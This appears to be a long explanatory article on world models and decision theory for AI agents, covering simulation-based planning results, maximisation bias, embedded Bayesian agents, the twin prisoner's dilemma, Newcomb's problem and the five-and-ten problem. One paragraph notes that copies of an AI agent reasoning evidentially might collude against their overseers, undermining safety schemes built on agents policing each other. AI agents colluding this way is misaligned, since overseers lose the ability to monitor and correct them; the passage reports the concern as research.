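An agent using Qwen3-8B, a small language model, succeeded in 41.4% of simulated household tasks when it used a world model to simulate before acting, compared with 19.3% for an agent that reasoned before acting but did not simulate. The acting model received no extra training in either case, but Liu and colleagues had trained the world model on experience from these environments, which may explain part of the gain. When they also trained the agent to decide how far ahead to imagine, it succeeded in 88.6% of tasks, compared with 82.1%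 for the best competing method.

Access to a simulator doesn't guarantee such gains. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models from 2024 and 2025 test actions in an exact copy of their environment. In the interactive tasks, most did worse on average with the copy than without it, although the GPT-5 family was an exception. Across all the tasks, which included questions about images, some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. The copy's predictions were accurate, so the agents must have gone wrong in deciding when to simulate or what to conclude. SimuRA leaves less room for such mistakes because its program simulates every proposal and compares the scores.

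### The highest average is too high

Picking the best of several noisy averages introduces an error of its own. Suppose an agent knows that a safe action pays 0.6. It also has some risky actions that each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, so each is worth 0.5. It estimates the value of each risky action from four rollouts:

| Number of risky actions | Average of the highest estimate | Probability of choosing a risky action |
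|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 98% |

Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest one probably belongs to an action that was lucky in its four rollouts. This is called maximisation bias. With ten risky actions, the agent almost always chooses an action worth 0.5 over one worth 0.6. With 100 rollouts per action, it would make this mistake only about 16% of the time.

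An agent can also run new rollouts for the winning action and use only those to estimate its value. This removes the bias from that estimate, because the new rollouts weren't used to choose the action. But more rollouts can't correct an error in the model. If the model overrates some actions, a search through thousands of candidates is likely to find them.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

Each simulated step builds on the one before, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it and may lead to situations unlike any in the training data. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports one-step accuracies of about 99% for language models in structured text environments. At that accuracy, if mistakes were independent and never corrected, 90% of ten-step simulations would be free of mistakes, but only 61% of fifty-step simulations would be. At 90% accuracy, only 35% of ten-step simulations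 would be free of mistakes.

Liu and colleagues compared the facts in imagined situations with those in the real ones and found that the imagined facts became less accurate as the horizon grew. The agent's success rate increased as the horizon grew to three steps, then declined. Letting the agent choose its horizon at each step worked better than any fixed horizon and used less computation.

Other systems keep their simulations short. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) limits plans to two steps for web-browsing questions whose operations are highly uncertain. SimuRA simulates only one step, but that step can be as broad as "explore the website", which covers several clicks.

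### Plausible videos and rare actions

Even when the records meet Yu's three conditions, including positivity, a model may predict an action badly if the records seldom contain it.

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that generate a video of what would follow an action. For each candidate, the planner sets the action, generates several videos, and averages how well they end. The tests included a simulated robot arm and a task of pushing blocks across a table. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best action, scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random action averages 1.

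They varied how often the training data departed from a default action. Averaged over four sets of tasks, an ordinary model's regret was 0.13 when 25% of the recordings showed other actions, 0.26 when 5% did, and 0.69 when only 0.5% did.

Video quality did not indicate which decisions were good. In the simulated block-pushing task, the 22% of decisions with the most accurate videos, by a standard pixel-based measure, had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the other decisions.

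Kim and colleagues propose a different test, which they call a certificate. It takes the predicted advantage of the planner's choice over each alternative and subtracts a margin that grows with the model's measured error and with how rarely the relevant actions appear in the training data. The test accepts a decision only if no alternative could be better by more than a small tolerance. It accepted 22% of decisions, and these had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest.

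When the test fails, the proposed method gives the relevant actions more weight in training if the data contain a few examples of them, and collects new examples if the data contain almost none. In the block-pushing task with the least varied data, 300 new recordings of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while the same number from the old behaviour policy reduced it only to 0.38.

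More computation helped only when the data covered the relevant actions. When 5% of the recordings showed other actions, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 reduced the ordinary model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5% did, regret stayed at about 0.75. Kim and colleagues warn that a larger search makes over-optimism more likely, but in this test it mostly just failed to help.

### Accurate models that can't tell actions apart

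A model can also predict well on average but miss small differences between the outcomes of actions that matter for choosing among them. Suppose a robot wants to bring a cube closer to a goal. The true distances after pushing left, waiting and pushing right would be 9, 10 and 11 cm. One model predicts 10 cm for every action, with an average squared error of about 0.67. Another predicts 12, 13 and 14 cm, with an average squared error of 9. Despite the larger error, only the second model's predictions lead the robot to push left, which is the best action.

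Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that predict a numerical summary of the next camera image. Most of an image stays the same from one moment to the next, so a model can achieve a low error by predicting almost no change. They tested planners on moving a cube from difficult starting positions, where the gripper was not yet touching it. The model with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 3.7% of attempts. Their own model, AD-WM, succeeded in 52.0%, although it had the highest error of the five versions they compared. (The models use different summaries, so their errors are not strictly comparable.)

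AD-WM makes two changes. It predicts the change from the current summary instead of the whole next summary, and its training rewards predictions from which another network can work out the action. The first change alone raised success to 34.7%. On a real robot arm, AD-WM completed 32 of 45 basic pick-and-place attempts, compared with 19 of 45 for an existing model. People supplied the intermediate goals, so the trial tested only short plans. AD-WM also improved the average success rate in four of five simulated environments, but in the block-pushing environment PushT the rate fell from 94% to 92%.

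Qiu and colleagues also found that how well a model ranked all 300 candidate sequences was a poor guide to success in the cube task. A better guide was whether the 30 sequences it kept included one that was nearly the best. This makes sense because the cross-entropy method discards the other 270.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, looked at real transitions instead of predicted ones. They measured how well a simple network could recover an action from a model's summaries of the real situations before and after it. In a cube task from the same benchmark, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for prediction accuracy. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly.)

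Their fix trains the model so that actions can be recovered from these real transitions, which raised success in the cube task from 74% to 84%. Using predicted transitions instead raised it only to 78%. A model receives the action as an input, so it can leave a trace of the action in its prediction without getting the effect right, as if a video model wrote "push left" in the corner of the picture. Chen and colleagues found that networks trained to read actions from such predictions often failed on real transitions.

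The results for AD-WM support the same conclusion. By default, AD-WM recovers actions from predicted transitions. When Qiu and colleagues switched one of its two recovery objectives to real transitions, success from difficult starts rose from 52.0% to 60.7%.

How the training tests for the action also matters. A common method trains a network to predict the action's numerical value and penalises the squared error, so the best prediction is an average of the possible values. Lee, Suh and Lee (2026), in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions*, show that this method can miss useful information. Suppose an action includes a number that is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and only its size affects how far an object moves. The distance moved reveals the number's size but not its sign, so the best prediction remains 0 and the squared error doesn't fall. The training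 therefore doesn't push the model to record the distance.

Lee and colleagues instead train a network to pick out the real action from a list of plausible alternatives. Knowing the distance helps because it rules out actions of the wrong size. Their approach raised the average success rate across five tasks and two planning methods from 51.5% to 60.8%, while the squared-error method reached 53.9%.

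## When the agent is part of the world it models

A robot that runs the same program as a hundred others can learn something about them from its own actions. An ordinary environment model can't represent this, because it contains no probabilities for the robot's actions. Self-AIXI has these probabilities, but keeps them separate from its beliefs about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that model their own actions and the environment together, and call such a model a universe.

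### Models that also predict the agent

A universe λ (lambda) gives the probability of each next action after a history, λ(a | h), like a policy. It also gives the probability of each next percept after a history and an action, λ(e | h, a), like an environment model. An agent that doesn't know which universe it lives in gives each possible universe a weight and averages them into a mixture universe, ρ (rho). Meulemans and colleagues call an agent that plans with such a mixture an embedded Bayesian agent.

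Bayes' rule now applies twice in each step, once for the action and once for the percept:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

Models A and B, with their weights of 0.4 and 0.6, become universes once they include probabilities for the agent's actions. Suppose the agent picks x with probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. The overall probability of x is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so supposing x as evidence raises the weight of A to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73:

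| | Weight at the start | Probability of x | Weight given x | Weight given y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

To plan, the agent has to extract from the mixture a function that takes an action and returns probabilities of percepts. It can do so by conditioning or by setting:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

ρ(e | h, do(a)) = Σ_λ w(λ | h) · λ(e | h, a)

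Action x gives a reward of 1 under A and 0 under B, so its expected reward over one step is 0.73 if the agent conditions on the action and 0.4 if it sets the action. Action y gives a reward of 0.5 under both A and B. The agent therefore takes x if it conditions and y if it sets.

Among 1,000 agents distributed according to the mixture, 440 would take x, and 320 of those would receive a reward of 1. If all 1,000 took x, only 400 would receive it. According to Meulemans and colleagues, an agent that conditions on its action acts as if its choice decided which universe it lives in. It looks for the action that would concentrate its beliefs on universes with high rewards.

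But neither universe describes this agent correctly, because an agent that conditions takes x with certainty, not with probability 0.8 or 0.2. Everitt and colleagues accept a similar mismatch in their own models, where the policy is deterministic but the model gives every action a nonzero probability. They assume that the model is still accurate in the respects that matter for planning.

Meulemans and colleagues instead ask when the agent would learn the truth. They show that if the true universe is in the mixture, the agent's predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the correct ones. Including the true universe is harder than including the true environment in an ordinary mixture, because the universe contains the agent and so changes whenever a designer changes the agent's starting weights or planning method. The set of universes must contain the agent that uses it, and the paper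 constructs such sets with imaginary devices like the reflective oracle.

### When the action carries no news about the environment

Giving an agent probabilities for its own actions doesn't by itself make conditioning differ from setting. Suppose the agent may be running policy P, which picks x with probability 0.8, or policy Q, which picks it with probability 0.2. It gives P a weight of 0.4 and thinks that its policy has nothing to do with whether A or B is the right environment. There are then four universes, and each one's weight is the product of the weights of its parts:

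| Universe | Weight | Probability of x | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P in A | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| Q in A | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
| P in B | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| Q in B | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.072 |

The last column adds up to 0.44, of which the two universes with environment A contribute 0.176. The weight of A given x is therefore 0.176 / 0.44 = 0.4, the same as before. The action has changed the agent's beliefs about its policy (P has risen from 0.4 to 0.73) but not about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this holds at every later step, so an embedded agent with independent beliefs about itself and its environment makes the same choices as an ordinary one.

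When the beliefs do depend on each other, an action can be informative even if it has no effects. A two-universe example from Meulemans and colleagues has the same structure as Schwarz's case against conditioning on interventions. In Schwarz's case, conditioning raised the probability of an outcome from 0.5 to 0.82, even though the agent couldn't affect that outcome.

 

A designer could store the figure of 0.82 in a single environment model and give that model to an ordinary agent, which would then choose exactly as the embedded agent does. But the ordinary agent would be certain of its environment, while the embedded agent knows it could be in either universe. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this difference matters for agents that use their uncertainty to decide what to explore, as in Thompson sampling.

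### Actions already taken

An agent that sets its next action must still decide whether its earlier actions are evidence about the hidden state. Under the causal rule of Everitt and colleagues they are, as the example of the delayed illness showed. For Meulemans and colleagues, setting means that only percepts, never actions, change the weights.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose an agent with universes A and B has just taken y, and has two steps left. The reward of 0.5 did not help it distinguish A from B. If only percepts count as evidence, A still has a weight of 0.4, above the threshold of 1/3 for two steps, so the agent tries x. If the past action counts as well, the weight of A has dropped to 0.14 and the agent stays with y.

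The right treatment depends on how the action came about. If the parasite helped cause the petting, an agent that has petted the kitten has learned something about its own health, and ignoring this would discard information. If the agent chose by a calculation that the hidden state couldn't affect, counting the choice as evidence is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues found in imitators. The notation do(a) doesn't determine how to treat a past action, because it covers only the action that the agent is now considering.

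Past actions can also entrench a mistake for an agent that conditions throughout, as they did for the agent that stayed on its island. After taking y once, such an agent would give A a weight of only 0.4 when it next supposed x, so if it planned only one step ahead, it would take y again. Meulemans and colleagues warn that an agent can get trapped in this way if it takes any departure from its usual behaviour as a sign that it lives in a poor universe. They prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some starting beliefs make that policy look best to an embedded agent.

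### The argument for conditioning

Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless build their theory on conditioning. Their main argument has four steps:

1. An agent's decision is an event inside the universe, not an interference from outside.
2. Agents often resemble one another, so what one of them does is evidence of what others will do.
3. An agent that ignores this evidence makes less accurate predictions.
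4. Less accurate predictions lead to worse choices.

They accept that setting is correct for an agent separate from the system it models. Such an agent disturbs the system's normal course, and do(a) describes the disturbance. For an agent inside the universe, they regard do(a) as artificial, because nothing exists outside the universe to disturb it.

A causal theorist can agree that decisions have causes, like other events. People ask what a drug would do if a doctor prescribed it, even though every actual prescription has causes too. On this view, do(a) is a way of comparing options and doesn't imply that the agent is outside the world.

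The claim that agents resemble one another is easier to accept. Several AI systems may be copies of one base model, animals share genes, and unrelated agents may arrive at the same solution to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues also argue from Occam's razor that a universe containing one program twice has a shorter description than one containing two different programs of the same length, so a prior that favours short descriptions gives the first universe more weight. They prove that such a prior always links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its environment.

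However, their measure of similarity records any link, whatever its source. It compares the weight of a universe with the weight it would have if policy and environment were independent:

S(λ) = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where π and ν are the policy and the environment that make up λ. A parasite that makes its hosts pet kittens raises this number just as a twin does. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the link could in principle be arbitrary, but keep the name "functional similarity" because similar agents are the case that interests them.

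They prove that an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well, on average, as one that has the same beliefs about policies and about environments but treats the two as independent. The average is over histories that the universes themselves generate, weighted by the agent's prior. It therefore concerns the 440 agents who take x in the ordinary course of events, and for them 0.73 is the better prediction. A causal theorist will answer that the choice depends on a different number, the 400 in 1,000 who would gain if everyone took x.

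As the kitten example showed, accurate predictions can lead to a bad choice when the hidden state doesn't respond to the decision. The four steps would exclude this case only if they also required that the link between action and outcome still holds when the agent chooses by calculating. The link does hold for an exact copy, which performs the same calculation, but not for a parasite that affects only urges.

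Meulemans and colleagues also have a practical reason for conditioning on actions, which is that current sequence models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. This is a good reason to study agents that condition, but it doesn't show that they choose well. The conditional probabilities may describe the people who produced the training data. Ortega and colleagues' method of counterfactual teaching can train a sequence model to treat its own actions as interventions.

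### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The example that most favours conditioning is a game against an exact copy of oneself. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing what the other does. With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use, the agent receives:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If the agent sets its action, the probability q that the twin cooperates is the same for both options. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1, so defecting is always better by 1. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each receives 1.

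If the agent conditions on its own action, it expects its twin to do the same. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so both cooperate. This can hold even if the twin is an imperfect copy. If the other player matches the agent's choice with probability s, whether the agent cooperates or defects, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better whenever s is above 0.75.

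Everitt and colleagues note that ordinary causal graphs leave out the connection between the agent and its twin. Neither choice causes the other, but the twin defects if and only if the agent does, because the same computation produces both choices. They call this connection logical and consider its absence a flaw in the theories they formalised.

The agents may not know that they are copies. In another example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns some probability to the other being a copy, and the rest to the other being an independent draw from a range of possible policies. Because identical agents always make the same move, every round is evidence that they are copies. They defect until each thinks the other is more likely than not a copy, and cooperate from then on.

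For instance, suppose each agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that the other is a copy, and thinks an unrelated player would match its move half the time. The odds that the other is a copy start at 1 to 9 and double with every matching round. After four rounds they are 16 to 9, and from the fifth round both agents cooperate. Against an unrelated player, the first mismatch would rule out the copy hypothesis, and the agent would defect from then on.

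This outcome depends on the prior. If the agents think that a quarter of unrelated players would defect in every round, then even endless mutual defection can raise the odds that the other player is a copy at most fourfold, from 1:9 to 4:9. The two agents will then defect forever, even though they are still identical. To reach cooperation, they would need to start with a probability above 0.2 that the other player is a copy.

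Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a high starting probability for the copy hypothesis, because two identical agents take about half as many bits to describe as two different ones. But that compares only two particular universes. Two agents can differ in many more ways than they can be the same, and the small weights of the universes where they differ can add up to a large one. The argument shows that the copy hypothesis deserves some weight, but not whether that weight is enough.

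In classical game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player's policy is best given its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. These include beliefs about how the others' choices vary with the player's own. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be subjective embedded equilibria. When embedded agents play a game repeatedly and their mixtures include the true universe, they eventually get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium.

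Cooperation between copies isn't always welcome. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that some AI safety proposals rely on several agents to police one another, in the hope that they will settle on mutual defection. Agents that treat their own choices as evidence about the others' might instead collude against the people overseeing them.

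### Joint AIXI

AIXI's programs receive the agent's actions as input and print only percepts. The most direct way to put AIXI inside its own world is to let the programs print the whole history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It conditions on each action and plans optimally with the resulting probabilities. Conditioning on an action gives more weight to programs that predicted it well, whereas programs in AIXI never gain weight by predicting actions.

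Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter examined how well its joint mixture learns in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and the environment returns the same digit. AIXI's mixture learns this rule whatever the agent does, but the joint mixture doesn't always learn it. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the next, perfectly predictable percept keeps dropping well below 1, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero over time.

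No computer program can generate such a sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider it anyway because joint AIXI is itself uncomputable, so no program in its mixture describes how it chooses its actions. Without a better guarantee about the actions, they assume the worst case, as if an adversary had picked them.

The failure comes from programs that stop printing, which make the probabilities of the next symbols add up to less than 1. Dividing each of these probabilities by their total normalises the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. In the copying environment, then, the original mixture keeps giving substantial probability to the history ending, rather than to the wrong digit. Whether normalisation also helps in random environments is an open problem, though they think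 it unlikely.

They also describe a mixture that avoids the failure without normalising. It extracts an environment model from each joint model, then averages these models using weights that only percepts can change. This amounts to setting the actions. Whatever the agent does, this mixture gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so it inherits AIXI's ability to learn. Setting has a provable advantage over conditioning here, because the agent's actions don't shift the weights and so it can't mislead itself by behaving strangely.

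It is not known whether joint AIXI would ever act strangely enough to produce one of the bad sequences and mislead itself. If it never did, it would learn well. If its designers instead make the weights of policies and environments independent, the policies drop out of the predictions, as in the table of four universes. Wyeth and Hutter show that the remaining mixture is AIXI's own, up to a constant factor.

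### Setting the action, the policy or the algorithm

An agent that wants the twin's cooperation but also wants to pet the kitten might try setting something other than its action. MacDermott and colleagues compare the possibilities using mechanised causal graphs, which add a second node for each variable. This node, the variable's mechanism, determines how the variable responds to the variables that affect it. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy.

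In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's policy to its choice, and another runs from the policy to the predictor's mechanism, because the predictor bases its forecast on what sort of agent it faces. Setting only the choice leaves the prediction unchanged, so the agent takes both boxes. Setting the policy changes both the choice and the prediction, so the agent takes one box.

This is consistent with Everitt and colleagues' theorem that setting the whole policy predicts the same next percept as setting the next action. In that theorem, setting the policy means fixing each action from the present onwards, after the predictor has made its prediction, whereas in a mechanised graph the policy is a fact that the predictor could already have consulted.

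A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes separates the theories further. The predictor fills the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million and evaluates its options given that fact takes both boxes, whether it sets its action or conditions on it. Such agents rarely see the million, so with a predictor that is right 99% of the time they average $11,000, the same as agents who took both boxes in the original problem.

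An agent could instead evaluate whole policies without taking into account what it has seen. The policy "take one box if the second is full, and both if it is empty" earns

0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010 dollars

Decision theorists call this approach updateless, because the agent doesn't update on its observations before choosing. It does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. MacDermott and colleagues stress that evaluating policies is not enough, because if the agent compares policies but still assumes that the box is full, taking both boxes again earns $1,000 more.

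The problem also needs careful wording, because if the predictor simply forecasts whether the agent will take one box, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking one box only when the second is empty. In a graph, the choice and the prediction would depend on each other, forming a loop. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting predictions depend on the policy, for example on what the agent would do if it saw the million.

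Setting the policy still doesn't produce cooperation between twins, because physically setting one twin's policy leaves the other's unchanged, even though both come from the same source code. Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the agent suppose that its algorithm gives a certain output wherever it runs. The twin runs the same algorithm, so its choice changes too. MacDermott and colleagues represent this with an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's, which they call logical rather than physical.

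| What the agent does | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on its action, given what it sees | One box | Both | Cooperates |
| Sets its action, given what it sees | Both | Both | Defects |
| Sets its algorithm's output, given what it sees | One box | Both | Cooperates |
| Conditions on its policy, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| Sets its policy, updateless | One box | One box | Defects |
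| Sets its algorithm's output, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperates |

The last row is functional decision theory. Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory appears to belong there too, although MacDermott and colleagues find the two hard to compare because neither has a formal definition. Judging by the intended meaning of a logical arrow, an agent in the last row would also pet the kitten, since no parasite depends on what its algorithm outputs. An agent that sets its policy would also pet the kitten.

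The options in the table require different kinds of knowledge. Watching similar agents and recording how they fare is enough to condition on an action. Assigning actions to such agents at random would provide the knowledge needed to set an action, provided that no predictor can foresee the assignment. Assigning whole policies at random would do the same for setting a policy. No comparable experiment exists for setting an algorithm's output, because it would require observing a world in which the same program, with the same input, gave a different answer everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that functional decision theory can't yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would learn what it needs to know.

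They suggest conditioning on the policy instead, because this needs only observations and seems to disagree with functional decision theory only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking version of the kitten example. Meulemans and colleagues propose a similar solution. Their agent is uncertain which algorithm it is running, so it doesn't have to suppose that a fixed algorithm gives a different output. Supposing an action only shifts its beliefs towards universes in which it runs an algorithm that takes that action. This works as long as the agent remains uncertain about its own choice.

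## Supposing an action the agent knows it will not take

An agent that conditions on an action uses P(e | a) = P(a and e) / P(a). If it is certain that it won't take the action, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that is sure it won't pet the kitten therefore can't work out what to expect from petting it.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that any agent with perfect self-knowledge would know which actions it will not take. Standard probability theory gives probability 1 to whatever follows logically from facts the agent is certain of, so an agent certain of its own program and inputs would also be certain of what it will do. Real agents can't work out every consequence of what they know, but good self-prediction has almost the same effect. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues learn to predict themselves correctly when their mixture includes the true universe, so the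 probabilities they assign to actions they never take shrink towards zero.

The agent doesn't need the action's probability to set the action, because the hidden states keep their weights P(s). It only has to know P(e | s, a), which is easy if the environment model is a function that takes the action as an input. A designer can specify what petting the kitten is worth with and without the parasite, and the agent can look up both numbers even if it is certain it will leave the kitten alone. But if the agent must extract P(e | s, a) from joint probabilities of states, actions and percepts, it has to divide by P(s, a), which is zero whenever P(a) is zero.

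The difficulty also returns when the model describes the agent in enough detail to imply what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that an accurate description of a computer contains no single node for "the action", only transistors that obey physical laws. Supposing a different action then contradicts the rest of the description. A modeller can replace the transistors with one node and cut the arrows into it, but this may discard relevant facts, such as that some choices take more computation and might overheat the machine.

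### Giving every action some probability

Everitt and colleagues avoid the division by zero by requiring their models to be action-positive, meaning that in every hidden state, each action has a probability above zero after every history possible in that state. Meulemans and colleagues use a weaker condition, the "grain of uncertainty", which requires only that the mixture as a whole gives every history a positive probability. A mixture meets this condition if it includes a single universe in which everything happens at random.

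Either condition ensures that the conditional probabilities are defined, but they may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Its mixture gives weight 0.99 to a universe in which it always takes the five and receives 5, and weight 0.01 to a random universe in which it takes each bill half of the time and receives 0, 1, 5 or 10 with equal probability. Taking the ten has probability 0.005, all from the random universe, so its expected reward is (0 + 1 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 4. The expected reward for the five is almost 5, so the agent takes it. Its experience then confirms that it always takes the five, and it never corrects its estimate of 4 for the ten.

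Under action-positivity, the main universe would also have to include a prediction about the ten. If the ten had a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 10 in that universe, conditioning would value the ten at about 8, and the agent would take it. But with a probability of 0.0001, the value would be only about 4.1, because most of the probability of taking the ten would still come from the random universe. An agent that set the action would keep the weights at 0.99 and 0.01 and value the ten at 9.94 in both cases.

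Both remedies make the model partly wrong about an agent whose policy is deterministic. The model must also include a reason the agent would take the unlikely action, and that reason may distort the comparison between actions. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose left is worth 5, right is worth 10 and the damage subtracts 20. Conditioning on going right gives 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent goes left, and this reasoning is the only reason it almost never goes right. Soares and Fallenstein add that, given that it had taken the better action, such an agent would pay a significant sum to have someone reset it.

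The damage plays the same role as the parasite in the kitten example, and setting the action removes the damage from the comparison. But setting the action requires a prediction of what an undamaged agent would find on the right, and no undamaged agent goes there. The model must either contain that prediction as a separate row or give undamaged agents some chance of going right.

### Learning from experiments

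An agent can also make sure it actually takes every action now and then. Under epsilon-exploration, it acts at random in a small fraction ε of cases. If it faces similar choices often enough, it learns from experience what each action leads to.

The experiments lower the agent's average reward. An agent that picks a bill at random in 2% of rounds takes the $5 bill in 1% of rounds, and averages $9.95 instead of $10. In a repeated problem, the agent can make up the loss in later rounds by using what it has learned. A single choice has no later rounds, so the randomness serves only to make the conditional probabilities defined.

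The agent must also be unable to predict its own experiments. If it knew it was not about to experiment, the other actions would again have probability zero, and it could treat its past experiments as belonging to a different kind of situation. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that if the agent is too sure of its next action, it should take a different one.

Even unpredictable experiments can mislead an agent, because doing something once at random may have different results from doing it as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its program and wants someone who would never steal. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that happens only as a random experiment, or may forgive it as a one-off. If the job is worth 10 and a theft adds 5, the agent will conclude from its experiments that stealing is worth 15. But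 if it stole as a rule, the interviewer would see this in the program and not hire it.

The opposite error occurs when others can recognise an experiment and respond to it. Suppose a troll blows up a bridge whenever an agent crosses it as an experiment, but leaves it alone when the agent crosses deliberately. A safe crossing is worth 10, staying put 0, and an explosion −10.

| | Average in experiments | Average as normal behaviour |
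|---|---|---|
| Stealing from the employer | 15 | 0 |
| Crossing the bridge | −10 | 10 |

The agent never crosses deliberately, because every crossing it has tried ended in an explosion.

In Newcomb's problem, what an agent learns by trying actions at random depends on whether the predictor can foresee its choices. If the predictor can't, the opaque box is full equally often whichever action the agent tries, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more on average, the same difference the agent finds by setting its action. If the predictor foresees the choices with 99% accuracy, taking only the opaque box pays $990,000 on average and taking both pays $11,000, the same values the agent finds by conditioning on its action.

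### The five-and-ten problem

In Demski and Garrabrant's main example, which involves no chance, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows the text of the universe's program and its own, and tries to prove what follows from each action. The choice would be trivial with an ordinary environment model, a table that lists 5 for one bill and 10 for the other, but this agent has no such table.

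Let A be the agent's output and U the money it receives. The universe's program returns U = 10 if A = 10, and U = 5 if A = 5. The agent's program works as follows:

1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five.
3. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

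One would expect it to find no proof that favours the five. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, because it can prove this sentence, S:

"If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0."

In formal logic, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Any such sentence is therefore true when its "if" part is false. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
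2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x greater than y, since 5 is more than 0, and the agent takes the five.
3. The universe's program returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. Since the agent takes the five, "A = 10" is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
5. Hence, if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if S has a proof, then S is true".
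6. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves S itself.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, applies to proof systems that can express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if sentence X has a proof, then X is true", it can prove X. Steps 1 to 5 show only what would follow if S had a proof, and step 6 supplies the proof.

The system can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10". The two results don't contradict each other, because both are true in the logical sense when the agent doesn't take the ten. But only "U = 10" correctly predicts what would happen if it did. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S spurious. Searching longer doesn't correct the error, because it only gives the agent more time to find the proof.

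Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, whereas the agent's search must stop at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. The same result also has a benefit, as it allows programs that can write proofs about each other to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

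*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects to step 2 on the grounds that the agent might first find a proof that favours the ten and stop searching, and can't rule this out in advance. The program above doesn't stop for such a proof, so the argument still holds. The order of the proofs does matter for an agent that acts on the first one it finds. If that agent checks short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the correct values are very easy to prove here. But Demski and Garrabrant reply that spurious proofs can be short too, and hardly get longer when the universe is more complicated. If someone rewrites the universe's program to do the same thing in a less predictable way, the shortest proof may again be spurious.

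Adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a version of the problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. This agent isn't guaranteed to take the ten, because it can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take.

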